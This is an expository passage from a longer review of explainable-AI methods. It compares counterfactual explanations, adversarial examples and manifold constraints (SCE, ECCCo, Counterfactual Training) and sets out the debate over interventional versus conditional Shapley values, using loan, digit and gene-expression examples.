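where r₁ and r₂ are the radii within which the two searches succeed, measured from the original's code, and L is the most by which the decoder can stretch a distance. The bound follows simply from the fact that both outputs stay near the same starting point, so it would hold for any two searches of this kind. The identical objectives are the stronger finding. A person who wants to fool a classifier and a person who wants to explain it can run the same search on the manifold, so the constraint alone does not turn an attack into an explanation.

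Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the bounds on census, reoffending and German credit records, using logistic regression and neural networks, and found no violations. They also ranked the features by how much each method changed them. For neural networks on the census and reoffending data, the average rank correlation between a counterfactual method and an attack was 0.92 to 1.00 when both searched the same space, and 0.63 to 0.74 when only one of them used a generative model. The formulas for linear models are only approximations for neural networks. The experiments show that the methods select similar changes in tabular data, but they provide no direct evidence about invisible changes in images.

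### Accidental variation along the manifold

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann et al., 2025) argues that image explanations need more than a manifold constraint. A classifier's score has small accidental bumps and dips, both along the manifold and away from it. A search for the smallest realistic change can stop at such a dip and return an image that flips the decision without showing what the classifier generally responds to.

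They adapt three requirements from a 1993 work on expert systems. Fidelity means the change is plausible and the classifier responds strongly to it. Understandability means only a few recognisable features change. Sufficiency means the method offers several different counterfactuals, because a decision can depend on more than one feature. They value a poor-quality image that correctly reveals the features the classifier used more than a beautiful one that does not.

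Their method, Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), keeps the search on the manifold with a diffusion model, which turns noise into images step by step. It follows the gradients of a second classifier, which they train to imitate the original but with a smoother score, and stops when the original classifier's prediction changes. Other components restrict the change to a few regions of the image and prevent a second counterfactual from repeating the first.

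Bender and colleagues compared SCE with three other diffusion-based methods (ACE, DiME and FastDiME). To detect accidental flips, they trained another imitation of the classifier from a different random start and measured what share of the flips it reproduced. In one test, the classifier had to recognise smiling faces, and a copyright tag in the corner of the image correlated with smiling. DiME flipped 88.5% of the images, but the imitation reproduced only 12.4% of those flips. The share reproduced was 14.8% for FastDiME, 55.9% for ACE and 100% for SCE. On the same task without the tag, ACE did best with 98.0%, ahead of SCE with 92.6%.

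They also used the counterfactuals to repair classifiers that had learned a shortcut such as the tag. A simulated user, who knows which features should matter, inspects each counterfactual. If only the shortcut has changed, the counterfactual is added to the training data with the original image's label, and the classifier is retrained. The gain is the share of the classifier's errors that this removes, measured on data without the misleading correlation. A negative gain means the classifier got worse.

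| Task and classifier | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, with copyright tag, ResNet-18 | 37.8% | 3.0% | 8.3% | 69.6% |
| Smiling, with copyright tag, vision transformer | 16.0% | −0.4% | 0.2% | 30.9% |
| Brightness of a square, with misleading background, ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 9.3% | −3.3% | 93.4% |
| Tumour tissue, with misleading hospital of origin, ResNet-18 | 7.0% | −3.8% | 16.3% | 22.0% |

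The manifold constraint still accounted for much of SCE's performance. Without it, the share of flips on the squares that the imitation reproduced fell from 96.1% to 41.4%, and the gain fell from 93.4% to 32.8%. Removing the smoothing hurt SCE even more, since the method then flipped only 2% of the images.

The test with the imitation favours SCE somewhat, because SCE also searches with an imitation of the classifier. The test also counts a flip as a failure if the flip depends on the original classifier's specific weights, although those weights produced the decision. The repair results are more persuasive because they measure accuracy.

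A paper from October 2026 with the same first author sets out stricter criteria and finds fault with SCE. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) require a faithful counterfactual to meet three conditions. It must lie on the manifold, realistic images in its immediate neighbourhood must get the same new class, and the change must point in the direction of w, the dominant normal (the perpendicular) of the nearby decision boundary:

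|cos(x − x', w)| ≈ 1

The first and third conditions can conflict. In the income-and-deposits example, the closest counterfactual has a cosine of 1 but is far off the manifold, while the most probable approved profile has a cosine of only 0.33.

Nobody can check these conditions directly in images, so Bender and colleagues use substitutes and warn that an adversarial pattern can pass nearly all of them. If a pattern fools every classifier trained on the same data, the imitation will reproduce the flip. They report that SCE often adds masks and textures that make faces look unreal, and they attribute its high scores partly to this. They consider only the gain immune, because a classifier learns nothing from retraining on a meaningless pattern.

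Their new method changes one learned feature of a large pretrained image model at a time, and keeps that feature within the range observed in the data. For a classifier of blond hair, the imitation reproduced 82.7% of the new method's flips and 96.5% of SCE's, yet the new method had the higher gain, 35.5% to 23.4%. On the squares, SCE still had the higher gain, 90.6% to 77.0%. However, DiME's gain on the squares was 9.3% in the 2025 paper and averages 69.1% in the new one. The two papers measure accuracy somewhat differently, but a gap this large makes rankings by gain unreliable when they are based on a single set-up.

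### What an invisible flip is worth

As with pockets, opponents of the constraint can reply that an invisible change that flips the output is an important part of the model's behavior. Freiesleben imagines a postal service that reads handwritten digits automatically and pays €5 for every misdelivered item. A few dots around a 0 make the system read it as a 5, and a fraudster could print such digits on letters for profit. The postal service needs to know this, and a method that only returns realistic digits may never reveal it.

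Researchers still dispute why adversarial examples exist, and the answer affects whether the flip also reveals what the classifier has learned. Freiesleben describes an early view that adversarial examples lie in low-probability regions covered by neither the training nor the test data. A flip caused by an invisible change would then show only how the classifier behaves outside the data it was trained and tested on. Ilyas and colleagues (2019), whose work Freiesleben also discusses, trace adversarial examples to patterns that predict the class in the training data but that people do not use. In that case, the invisible pattern is part of what the classifier learned, and an explanation restricted to recognisable changes leaves it out.

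Even so, an invisible flip reveals little about a single decision. If almost every photograph has one, its existence cannot explain why the classifier put this photograph in this class. Developers learn more from the size of the smallest change that flips the class, which they can compare across images and models. They also need recognisable counterfactuals to find shortcuts, as the repair experiments show. In the 2026 paper, Bender and colleagues found that a classifier of railway cars treated a view down the tracks as evidence of a freight car. Retraining raised its average accuracy across groups of images from 96.4% to 97.2%.

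The simpler objection to an invisible change that flips the classification is that the person affected by the decision cannot understand it. Freiesleben defines a counterfactual explanation as a presentation of a counterfactual that a human can understand, and two pictures that look identical do not meet that condition, however probable either of them is. The image case therefore supports requiring recognisable changes more than requiring probable ones. In a loan file, by contrast, every feature already has a name, so an applicant can read the closest counterfactual as easily as a realistic one. A bank that wants to constrain its explanations to the manifold needs a different argument, such as the risk that an applicant who follows the advice will be refused again.

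## Digits and house prices: does a realistic counterfactual show what the model learned

A counterfactual that people can recognise may still reveal little about the classifier, because everything that makes it recognisable may come from a generative model. Altmeyer and colleagues develop this objection using a single handwritten digit. They trained a small neural network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it classified more than 90% of the test images correctly. They then used three methods to look for changes that would make the network classify a particular nine as a seven.

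Wachter and colleagues' method returned an image that is hard to distinguish from the original nine. A 2021 method by Schut and colleagues, which searches for inputs that the network classifies with high confidence, returned what looks like an adversarial example. Only REVISE, Joshi and colleagues' latent-space search, produced an image that resembles a seven. All three are valid counterfactuals, because the network gave each a very high probability of being a seven.

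### What the generative model contributes

Most people would choose the REVISE image. But REVISE searches only among images its decoder can generate, and the decoder learned the shape of a seven from the data, not from the network. The network guides the search and determines whether the result is valid. If we replaced it with a network that reacts to stray specks, REVISE could still return a well-formed seven, as long as the new network classified it as a seven.

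The REVISE image is accurate in that the network does classify it as a seven. In *ECCCos from the Black Box*, a companion essay to the paper, Altmeyer (2024) grants that such an image shows the network is "not entirely ignorant" of meaningful patterns. But it does not show that the network requires a well-formed seven, because the network classifies a barely altered nine as a seven just as readily. Someone who sees only the realistic image may trust the network more than they should. In the doctoral dissertation *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, Altmeyer (2026) argues more generally that "inducing plausibility at all costs is a misguided paradigm for explainable AI".

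### The distribution that a classifier implies

Altmeyer and colleagues want counterfactuals to be faithful first and plausible second. A counterfactual for class y is plausible if it is drawn from p(x | y), the true distribution of inputs in that class, and faithful if it is drawn from p_θ(x | y), the distribution that a model with weights θ has learned for that class.

An ordinary classifier does not come with a distribution of inputs. It takes an input and returns class probabilities. To get a distribution, Altmeyer and colleagues use an idea from energy-based modelling. A network computes a score s_y(x) for each class, known as a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

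p(y | x) = exp(s_y(x)) / Σ_k exp(s_k(x))

They define the energy of an input for class y as the negative score, E(x | y) = −s_y(x), and treat inputs with low energy as probable:

p_θ(x | y) ∝ exp(−E(x | y)) = exp(s_y(x))

Raising the score by 1 therefore makes an input about 2.7 times as probable under the model.

Computing these probabilities exactly would require a sum over all possible inputs, so they draw samples instead. The procedure, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, starts from a random input and repeats the step

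x ← x − (ε²/2) · ∇E(x | y) + ε · r

where ∇E is the gradient of the energy and r is random noise. The gradient term moves the input towards lower energy, and the noise keeps the samples from all ending up in the same place. With enough small steps, the inputs follow the implied distribution.

In practice, *ECCCos from the Black Box* takes 500 steps and, following common practice, sets the step size and the noise separately. Each step subtracts the full gradient and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, whereas the formula requires about 1.4 for a step of that size. The procedure is therefore close to a plain search for the inputs with the highest score, and its samples probably cluster more tightly than the definition implies. The paper notes that the learned distribution looks too sharp in one plot.

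The definition also sets no cut-off for what counts as a high probability. Almost any input has some probability under the model, so without a cut-off a single counterfactual can't pass or fail. *ECCCos from the Black Box* credits the researchers Nico Potyka and Francesco Leofante with pointing out this gap, and accepts that the definition needs refining.

### Two distances

To compare methods, Altmeyer and colleagues replace both definitions with average distances. A counterfactual's implausibility is its average distance from a sample of real cases in the desired class, and its unfaithfulness is its average distance from the inputs the sampling procedure generated for that class. They use Euclidean distance for tabular data and a measure of structural dissimilarity for images, and acknowledge that the results depend on this choice.

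Average distance is a poor substitute for density. Suppose the real cases of a class form a ring with a radius of 1. The empty centre is at distance 1 from every case, while a real case is on average 1.27 away from the others. The measure therefore scores the empty centre as more plausible than every real case. One of the paper's test datasets does consist of concentric circles. The paper uses an average because the nearest real case might be an outlier, but averaging biases the measure towards the middle of the class.

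### How ECCCo works

Their method, ECCCo (Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals), does without a generative model. It starts at the original input and follows the gradient to minimise

classification loss + λ₁ · distance + λ₂ · energy + λ₃ · set size

The first two terms play the same roles as in the method of Wachter and colleagues. The energy term favours inputs with a high score for the desired class and is meant to make the result faithful.

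The set-size term penalises uncertainty, which the method estimates by conformal prediction. The model first classifies held-out cases with known labels, and the results set the probability below which the method rules out a label. For a new input, the method then lists the labels that remain possible. The penalty is higher if the list contains both "seven" and "nine" than if it contains only "seven". ECCCo uses a smoothed version of the list's size so that the search can follow its gradient.

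The energy term seems to contribute most to ECCCo's faithfulness. On the house-price data below, removing the set-size term changed ECCCo's unfaithfulness for an ensemble of ordinary networks from 3.69 to 3.70. Altmeyer and colleagues still consider the set-size term important because the full objective usually gave the best results, but a later paper with the same first author drops it.

They also tested a variant, ECCCo+, which searches only along the main directions in which the data vary. This reintroduces some knowledge of the data, though much less than a generative model would.

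### House prices

The clearest results come from a two-class dataset of California house prices. Altmeyer and colleagues explained an ensemble of five ordinary neural networks and an ensemble of joint energy models, networks trained to classify inputs and to generate realistic ones. This training lowers the energy of real cases and raises the energy of the model's own samples until the samples are hard to tell from real cases. The table shows average scores for valid counterfactuals, where lower is better.

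| Method | Ordinary ensemble: unfaithfulness | Ordinary ensemble: implausibility | Joint energy ensemble: unfaithfulness | Joint energy ensemble: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |

For the ordinary ensemble, faithfulness and realism diverge. ECCCo's counterfactuals are 7% closer to the model's samples than REVISE's, but more than three times as far from real cases. For the joint energy ensemble, the two aims nearly coincide, and REVISE is as faithful as ECCCo even though it relies on a separate generative model. This fits Altmeyer and colleagues' central claim that a faithful counterfactual is realistic if the model has learned what real cases look like, and unrealistic otherwise.

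The method of Wachter and colleagues, which seeks the closest counterfactual, gives the least faithful results for both ensembles. Its distance penalty keeps the counterfactual near the original, where the score for the new class is still fairly low. By this measure, researchers who reject the manifold constraint because they want faithful explanations should also reject the closest counterfactual.

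Here, "learning the data" means learning which inputs are common. The ordinary networks did not learn this because nobody trained them to. Their ensemble was still slightly better at the task a user would care about, classifying 88% of the test cases correctly compared with 86% for the joint energy ensemble.

REVISE also often failed to reach the desired class, which the averages over valid counterfactuals do not show. It succeeded in only 74% of attempts with the ordinary ensemble and 62% with the joint energy ensemble, whereas ECCCo always succeeded. Both methods required large changes. For the ordinary ensemble, the changes summed over all features averaged 5.42 for REVISE and 4.77 for ECCCo, compared with 1.05 for the method of Wachter and colleagues.

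ECCCo is not always the most faithful method. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about borrowers in financial distress, REVISE scored better than ECCCo for the joint energy ensemble on both unfaithfulness (1.05 against 1.29) and implausibility (0.74 against 0.94). These averages include failed attempts, and 40% of REVISE's attempts failed.

The absolute values of unfaithfulness mean little. The appendix includes two versions of ECCCo without the energy term, one of them based on a variant that Altmeyer and colleagues discarded. For the ordinary ensemble on the house-price data, the two versions have the same implausibility, uncertainty, size of change and validity to two decimals, so they presumably produce the same counterfactuals. Yet one has an unfaithfulness of 4.05 and the other 1.24. The difference must come from the samples or from how the distance was computed.

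### Digits

On the digits, the methods differed very little in faithfulness. For a small network like the one in the opening example, unfaithfulness was 0.243 for ECCCo, 0.248 for REVISE and 0.247 for the method of Wachter and colleagues. The gap between the first and last of these is less than 2%, though it is unlikely to be chance because it is more than two standard deviations across repeated runs. For LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, ECCCo and REVISE both scored 0.248. Implausibility varied much more, and for the small network it was highest for ECCCo, at 0.420, compared with 0.301 for REVISE.

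The implausibility measure does not agree well with how people judge the images either. REVISE scored slightly better on it than ECCCo+, but Altmeyer and colleagues found the ECCCo+ images much better by eye.

The pictures are more convincing than these numbers. *ECCCos from the Black Box* uses ECCCo to turn the same nine into a seven for four models. The seven is grainy for a single ordinary network and becomes progressively more recognisable for an ensemble of ordinary networks, a joint energy model and an ensemble of joint energy models. The essay argues that a grainy seven is the right result for the single network, because that network is sensitive to meaningless changes and an explanation should expose this weakness. REVISE would conceal the difference between the models. But a more recognisable seven does not indicate a more accurate model, as the single network classified 95% of the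 test digits correctly and the ensemble of joint energy models only 90%.

### Same decisions, different distribution

The definition of faithfulness has a deeper problem, because two models can agree on every possible input and still imply completely different distributions. Adding the same function h(x) to the score of every class doesn't change any class probability or decision, since the factor exp(h(x)) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula above for p(y | x) and cancels. The implied distribution has no such denominator, so it changes from exp(s_y(x)) to exp(s_y(x) + h(x)).

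In the income-and-deposits model, let the score for approval be 2·x1 − x2 − 1 and the score for refusal be 0 for everyone, so that the model approves the same applicants as before. The implied density of approved profiles is then proportional to exp(2·x1 − x2), which grows without limit as income rises and deposits fall, so no proper distribution exists unless the features are bounded.

Subtracting ½·(x1² + x2²) from both scores gives the approved profiles a Gaussian distribution centred on (2, −1), which lies in the direction of the closest counterfactual and far off the manifold. Subtracting ½·x'S⁻¹x instead, where S is again the covariance matrix of the applicants, moves the centre to Sw = (1.01, 0.98), close to the most probable approved profile. Both versions approve the same applicants with the same probabilities, but a faithful counterfactual is unrealistic for the first and realistic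 for the second.

Altmeyer and colleagues could reply that they set out to describe what the network has learned, not only what it decides, and that the scores are part of the network. This is a good reply for a joint energy model, because its training also shapes the part of the scores that all classes share. Ordinary classifier training depends only on the class probabilities and, apart from any penalty on the weights, doesn't favor one shared part over another. The implied distribution of an ordinary network is therefore partly an accident of its architecture and starting weights. The unfaithfulness of 3.69 in the table is the distance to such a distribution.

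An applicant has even less reason to accept this definition of faithfulness, since only the decisions affect them. A bank could make its realistic explanations count as faithful by adding a suitable function to its model's scores, without changing any decisions. Only the energy term in ECCCo's objective has this problem, because the other terms depend only on the class probabilities and the distance from the original.

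ECCCo also cannot be used on decision trees or forests, because it needs gradients to estimate the implied distribution. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that its penalties could work with gradient-free searches, but they leave this to future research.

### Faithfulness to the decision boundary

Later work uses the term with a different meaning. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, start from the definition of Altmeyer and colleagues but argue that a classifier learns both a set of features and the boundaries between classes, and that a faithful counterfactual should correspond to both. Their method, Mirror-CFE, takes the features that the classifier computes from an image and moves them straight towards the boundary with the desired class. The classifier's decision flips just beyond the boundary. When the features reach the mirror image of their starting point,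 the probabilities of the two classes have swapped.

This version avoids the problem with shared scores, because the boundary depends only on the difference between two classes' scores, and anything added to both cancels out. But the result is a list of feature values, not an image. To turn it into a picture, Chowdhury and colleagues train an image generator on real images, although they criticise earlier methods for relying on generative models. When they trained the generator simply to stay close to the original image, it learned to flip the decision with invisible noise. They had to add a rule that makes distances between images match distances between features. So the picture still depends on how they trained the generator.

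### Changing the model instead

If a faithful counterfactual looks unrealistic because the model has learned the data badly, one can change the model. In January 2026, Altmeyer and three co-authors proposed this in *Counterfactual Training*. (Researchers in feature attribution have a similar option.) During training, the method repeatedly generates counterfactuals for the unfinished model and penalises it when they differ from real cases. The training objective is

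classification loss + λ_div · (E(x⁺ | y) − E(c | y)) + λ_adv · adversarial loss + λ_reg · energy penalty

where c is a counterfactual for class y and x⁺ a randomly chosen real case of that class. The second term lowers the energy of the real case and raises that of the counterfactual, so the model learns to score real cases above its own inventions. As the counterfactuals become more realistic, the two effects balance out. The adversarial loss uses counterfactuals from an early stage of the search, when no feature has changed by more than a small amount, and requires the model to keep the original label for them. The last term keeps the energies from growing too large.

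The method can also treat features such as age as fixed. It then ignores any difference in age between the counterfactual and the real case, which should make the model rely more on features that people can change. *Counterfactual Training* proves this for a linear classifier whose features are independent within each class, but it does not always hold elsewhere. The model's sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to zero on the credit card default data but rose from 0.16 to 0.71 on Give Me Some Credit.

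The next table compares networks trained this way with ordinary ones, using ECCCo to generate the test counterfactuals. For the digits, the top and bottom rows of pixels take the place of age.

| Data | Reduction in distance from real cases | Size of change needed, no feature fixed | Size of change needed, age fixed | Valid counterfactuals, ordinary training | Valid counterfactuals, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
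| Census records | 0% | +5% | −4% | 99% | 68% |
| California house prices | 11% | +33% | −44% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card defaults | 10% | −27% | +18% | 100% | 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | +22% | −66% | 100% | 94% |
| Digits | 6% | +41% | +35% | 100% | 100% |

For the census records, neither the distance nor the two changes in size differ significantly from zero. On the other datasets, counterfactuals moved closer to real cases, but only by about a tenth or less. *Counterfactual Training* reports reductions in implausibility of up to 90%, but that figure comes from artificial data (the concentric circles) and a second measure, which compares whole distributions. On the circles, this measure rounds to 0.00 with and without the method, so there was hardly any implausibility to remove. On the four tables of real data, it fell by 25% to 63%.

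The share of valid counterfactuals dropped sharply in two datasets. *Counterfactual Training* attributes this to the limited number of search steps, and argues that people care about how much they have to change, not how long a computer searches. But the table's distance and size figures cover only valid counterfactuals. More than a quarter of the new method's searches failed on the census and credit card data, and the remaining cases may be the easier ones.

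Training takes longer because each round includes thousands of searches, although using the method only in the second half of training seems to be enough. Accuracy on ordinary test data stayed about the same except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially. The models also became much more robust to small perturbations.

The experiments also support the original complaint about generative models. When REVISE supplied the counterfactuals during training, the improvements were usually smaller and implausibility sometimes increased. Altmeyer and co-authors had expected this, because the model being trained has little to learn from a counterfactual that a second model made realistic.

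It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from changes in the models' decisions. The second term of the objective trains the scores, including the part that all classes share, which gives the implied distribution a basis that it lacks in an ordinary classifier. But ECCCo uses the same scores to find counterfactuals in the test, so the counterfactuals could become more realistic even if no decision changed. The models' resistance to small perturbations shows that some decisions did change. A test with closest counterfactuals, which depend only on the decisions, would separate the effect of changed decisions from that of changed scores alone.

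If the method worked perfectly, the model's distribution would match the true one, and a counterfactual could be both faithful to the model and plausible. That would settle this part of the dispute for such a model, but the gains so far are too small. The method also changes the model instead of explaining it, so an applicant whom the old model refused still needs an explanation of the old model.

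Changing a model to improve its explanations can also make it less accurate. In the income-and-deposits example, the closest counterfactual is (0.40, −0.20), while approved applicants average about (1.5, 1.45). For a linear model, the second term of the objective adjusts each weight for approval in proportion to the difference between the real case and the counterfactual. It would therefore raise the weight on income by 1.1 units for every 1.65 units it adds to the weight on deposits, which would move the negative deposits weight towards zero. If deposits help the model only as a suppressor, its accuracy depends on that negative weight, and the classification loss would oppose this change. The bank would have to decide how much accuracy to give up to make its model's counterfactuals look like real applicants.

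## Loan applicants and leukaemia genes: true to the model or true to the data

Since 2019, researchers in feature attribution have argued over a similar question to the one about counterfactuals. A loan applicant might learn from a feature attribution that their income added two points to their score and their deposits took one away. To measure a feature's contribution, a method has to compare the model's output with and without that feature. But the model needs a value for every feature, so the method has to fill in the missing ones, and the resulting input may not resemble any real case.

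### Shapley values and the unknown features

Most of the dispute concerns Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among the players who produced it. In feature attribution, the players are the features. Suppose we learn an applicant's features one at a time and note how much each one changes the output we expect from the model. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its changes over all the orders in which we could have learned the features. Write v(S) for the output we expect when we know only the features in the set S. With M features,

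φ_i = (1 / M!) · Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

where R runs through all M! orders and S_R contains the features that come before i in order R. The values add up to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output.

The formula does not determine v. Let x_S be the applicant's known features and X_U the unknown ones, which vary as they do in the data. The two main choices are

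interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_U)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_U) | X_S = x_S]

The interventional version copies the unknown features from randomly chosen cases, while the conditional version copies them only from cases that match the applicant on the known features. If the features are independent, both give the same result. Otherwise, the interventional version also queries the model on combinations that rarely occur, such as a high earner's income with a low earner's deposits.

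The dispute began with SHAP, the method that made Shapley values popular in machine learning in 2017. Lundberg and Lee defined v as the conditional expectation but approximated it with the interventional one, which was much easier to compute. Some researchers tried to correct this, and others replied that the approximation was better than the definition.

### The arguments for each version

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) argues that Shapley values should account for dependence between features. It treats v(S) as the best guess at the model's output for someone who knows only the features in S, and the conditional expectation is the guess with the smallest average squared error. The paper warns that treating the features as independent, as the interventional version does, "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model.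 In a model of mortgage default with 28 features, it reports a customer for whom the same group of features lowered the predicted risk more than any other group according to the interventional values, but raised it more than any other according to the conditional values. Critics also object that the interventional version queries the model off the manifold, an objection made in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020).

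Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the approximation by separating a person's features from the numbers entered into the model. A person's income may affect their deposits, but changing the income field on a form does not change the deposits field. The fields cause the output. If we set some of them and let the others vary as usual, we get the interventional formula without needing to know what causes what in the world.

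Their example is the model f(x1, x2) = x1, where the two features are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. When both are 1, the output is ½ above average. The interventional version attributes all of this to x1. The conditional version gives each feature ¼, even though the model doesn't use x2, because knowing x2 is as informative as knowing x1.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, turn the objection into an axiom they call Dummy, which requires a feature's attribution to be zero if changing the feature never changes the model's output, whatever the other features are. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features. The model used only three, but the conditional values gave the other seven nonzero attributions too. An auditor checking whether a model uses a feature could wrongly conclude from such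 values that it does.

Sundararajan and Najmi also found that conditional values are very sensitive to sparse data. If nobody else in the data shares any of an applicant's exact values, the first feature we learn already identifies the applicant and gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature the same share, whatever the model does. Similar values can be counted as equal, but they found no clear rule for how similar the values should be.

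Both sides ran simulations, but these cannot settle the matter because each side took the values it favoured as the truth. Aas and colleagues used the conditional values. In a test with ten dependent features, the interventional values had an average error of 1.18, compared with 0.20 for their own best method. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and defined the truth as each feature's weight times its distance from the mean, which is the interventional value. They found errors in the conditional values.

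### The income-and-deposits model again

In the constructed example, the bank's model approves an application if 2·x1 − x2 ≥ 1, where x1 is income and x2 is deposits. The two have a correlation of 0.99. An applicant at (1, 1) is one standard deviation above average in both and scores 1, just enough for a loan. The average score is 0, so the attributions have to add up to 1.

For a linear model with weights β and feature means μ, the interventional values are

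φ_i = β_i · (x_i − μ_i)

which gives 2 for income and −1 for deposits.

For the conditional values, suppose first that we know only the applicant's income. We then expect deposits of 0.99 and a score of 2 − 0.99 = 1.01. If we know only the deposits, we expect an income of 0.99 and a score of 1.98 − 1 = 0.98. Averaging over the two orders gives

income: ½ · (1.01 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 0.98) = 0.515

deposits: ½ · (0.98 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1.01) = 0.485

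The conditional version attributes almost half of the score to deposits, although their weight in the model is negative. The same reversal occurred, for the same reason, when the most probable approved profile required the refused applicant to raise deposits. The numbers 1.01 and 0.98 are the entries of Sw, the covariances between each feature and the score, which we also used to calculate that profile. Swapping the model's weights changes the interventional values from (2, −1) to (−1, 2), but the conditional values only from (0.515, 0.485) to (0.485, 0.515).

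However, the interventional values depend on querying the model with unusual profiles. To find v for income alone, the method sets income to 1 and copies deposits from random applicants. In about four out of five of the resulting profiles, the gap between income and deposits is more than three standard deviations, compared with only one in 370 real applicants. This is harmless here because a linear model has the same weights everywhere. In a random forest, most of these profiles could fall in cells with no training data.

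Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice a "catch-22" in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Interventional values depend on the model's outputs for inputs it has learned little about. Conditional values require extra modelling of the data and depend on which features one decides to list. Suppose the bank's file contains a second copy of the deposits figure, which the model ignores. The conditional values become 0.35 for income and 0.325 for each copy, even though neither the model nor the applicant has changed. The interventional values stay at 2 and −1, with 0 for the copy.

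Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, propose to report both kinds of information. They split each conditional value into a direct part, which is the effect of changing that input alone, and a part that comes from what the feature reveals about the others. For the applicant at (1, 1), the split is

| Feature | Direct part | Part through the other feature | Conditional value |
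|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.01 | −0.495 | 0.515 |
| Deposits | −0.505 | 0.99 | 0.485 |

The direct part for deposits is negative again. The direct parts differ from the interventional values because the method still uses the known features to predict the unknown ones.

Michiels and colleagues think different people need different parts of an explanation. A convict whom a model rates as likely to reoffend wants to know whether the model used race directly. A patient rated as likely to have a heart attack, based only on a high heart rate, would benefit from learning that obesity plays a role, since losing weight could lower the heart rate. But this assumes that obesity causes the high heart rate, and conditional values only reflect that the two occur together.

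### The loan experiment

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right version depends on the purpose. They recommend interventional values for explaining a particular model and conditional values for learning about the world, and tested each recommendation with an experiment.

The first used records of loans issued through LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default and calculated both kinds of Shapley values for each applicant. They then ranked each applicant's features by one kind of value or the other and set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time in ranked order. After each step they recorded the predicted log odds of default, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. The predicted risk fell much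 further when they followed the interventional ranking.

This model's formula guarantees that result. The log odds in a logistic regression are a weighted sum of the features, so setting feature i to its average lowers them by exactly β_i · (x_i − μ_i), which is the feature's interventional value. Starting with the features that raise the risk most therefore lowers it at least as fast as any other order. Chen and colleagues give essentially this explanation. The experiment shows how large the advantage is on real records, but it couldn't have favoured the conditional values.

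Resetting one feature at a time also takes the applicant off the manifold. In the income-and-deposits example, the bank refuses an applicant at (−1, −1), who has a score of −1. The interventional values are −2 for income and 1 for deposits, so the test would reset income first. That moves the applicant to (0, −1), where they score 1 and get the loan. But the gap between income and deposits is now seven standard deviations, which practically no applicant has. If deposits instead rise with income, the score only reaches 0.01 and the bank refuses again.

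*MotionBench-XAI* (2026) warns of this problem in tests that remove or replace features in a fixed model, because such tests can confuse a feature's importance with the effect of feeding the model unusual data. An opposite test could let the other feature change along with the one being raised. Raising income to the average would then improve this applicant's score by 1.01, and raising deposits to the average would improve it by 0.98. These gains are nearly equal, as are the conditional values. Each version therefore does better on the test that treats the other features the same way it does.

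The advantage may also be smaller for other models and measures. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values on several risk datasets, using logistic regression and a decision-tree method. In a test that removes features in order of importance and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain, the interventional and conditional versions both averaged 0.16. This result does not contradict Chen and colleagues, because the test measures uncertainty rather than predicted risk, but it gives no sign of a general advantage.

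The loan experiment measures the model's score, but a better score doesn't necessarily make an applicant more likely to repay. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that a good model may rely on suppressor variables, and changing these can affect the model's output without affecting the real outcome. If the bank uses deposits only to remove noise from declared income, an applicant who moves money out of the account gets a higher score but is no more creditworthy. The LendingClub features also include age, which applicants can't change to match the average. In addition, everyone in the data had already received a loan.

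The experiment therefore supports using interventional values to identify which fields on the form moved the score, which an applicant needs to know to contest a refusal. It doesn't support using them alone to advise applicants who want a loan next year, because those applicants also need to know what else will change when they change one of those fields.

### The leukaemia experiment

For their second experiment, Chen and colleagues chose a task in which the model itself is of no interest. Cancer researchers train models to predict patients' responses to a drug from the activity of their genes, hoping to learn which genes determine the response. Chen and colleagues used real gene measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, but simulated the drug response so that they would know which genes determined it. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and set the response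 to the sum of those genes' activity plus some noise.

They then trained a Lasso model, a linear regression that gives many features a weight of exactly zero, and ranked the genes twice, once by the average size of their interventional Shapley values and once by that of their conditional ones. Both rankings found more of the 40 causal genes than a random list would have, and the conditional ranking found more than the interventional one at every position in the list.

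When several genes rise and fall together, Lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, and it may drop the causal gene. A dropped gene has an interventional Shapley value of zero. The conditional version shares credit within the group, so the causal gene still gets some. This breaks the Dummy axiom, but it helps here because a biologist would rather test several related genes than miss the right one.

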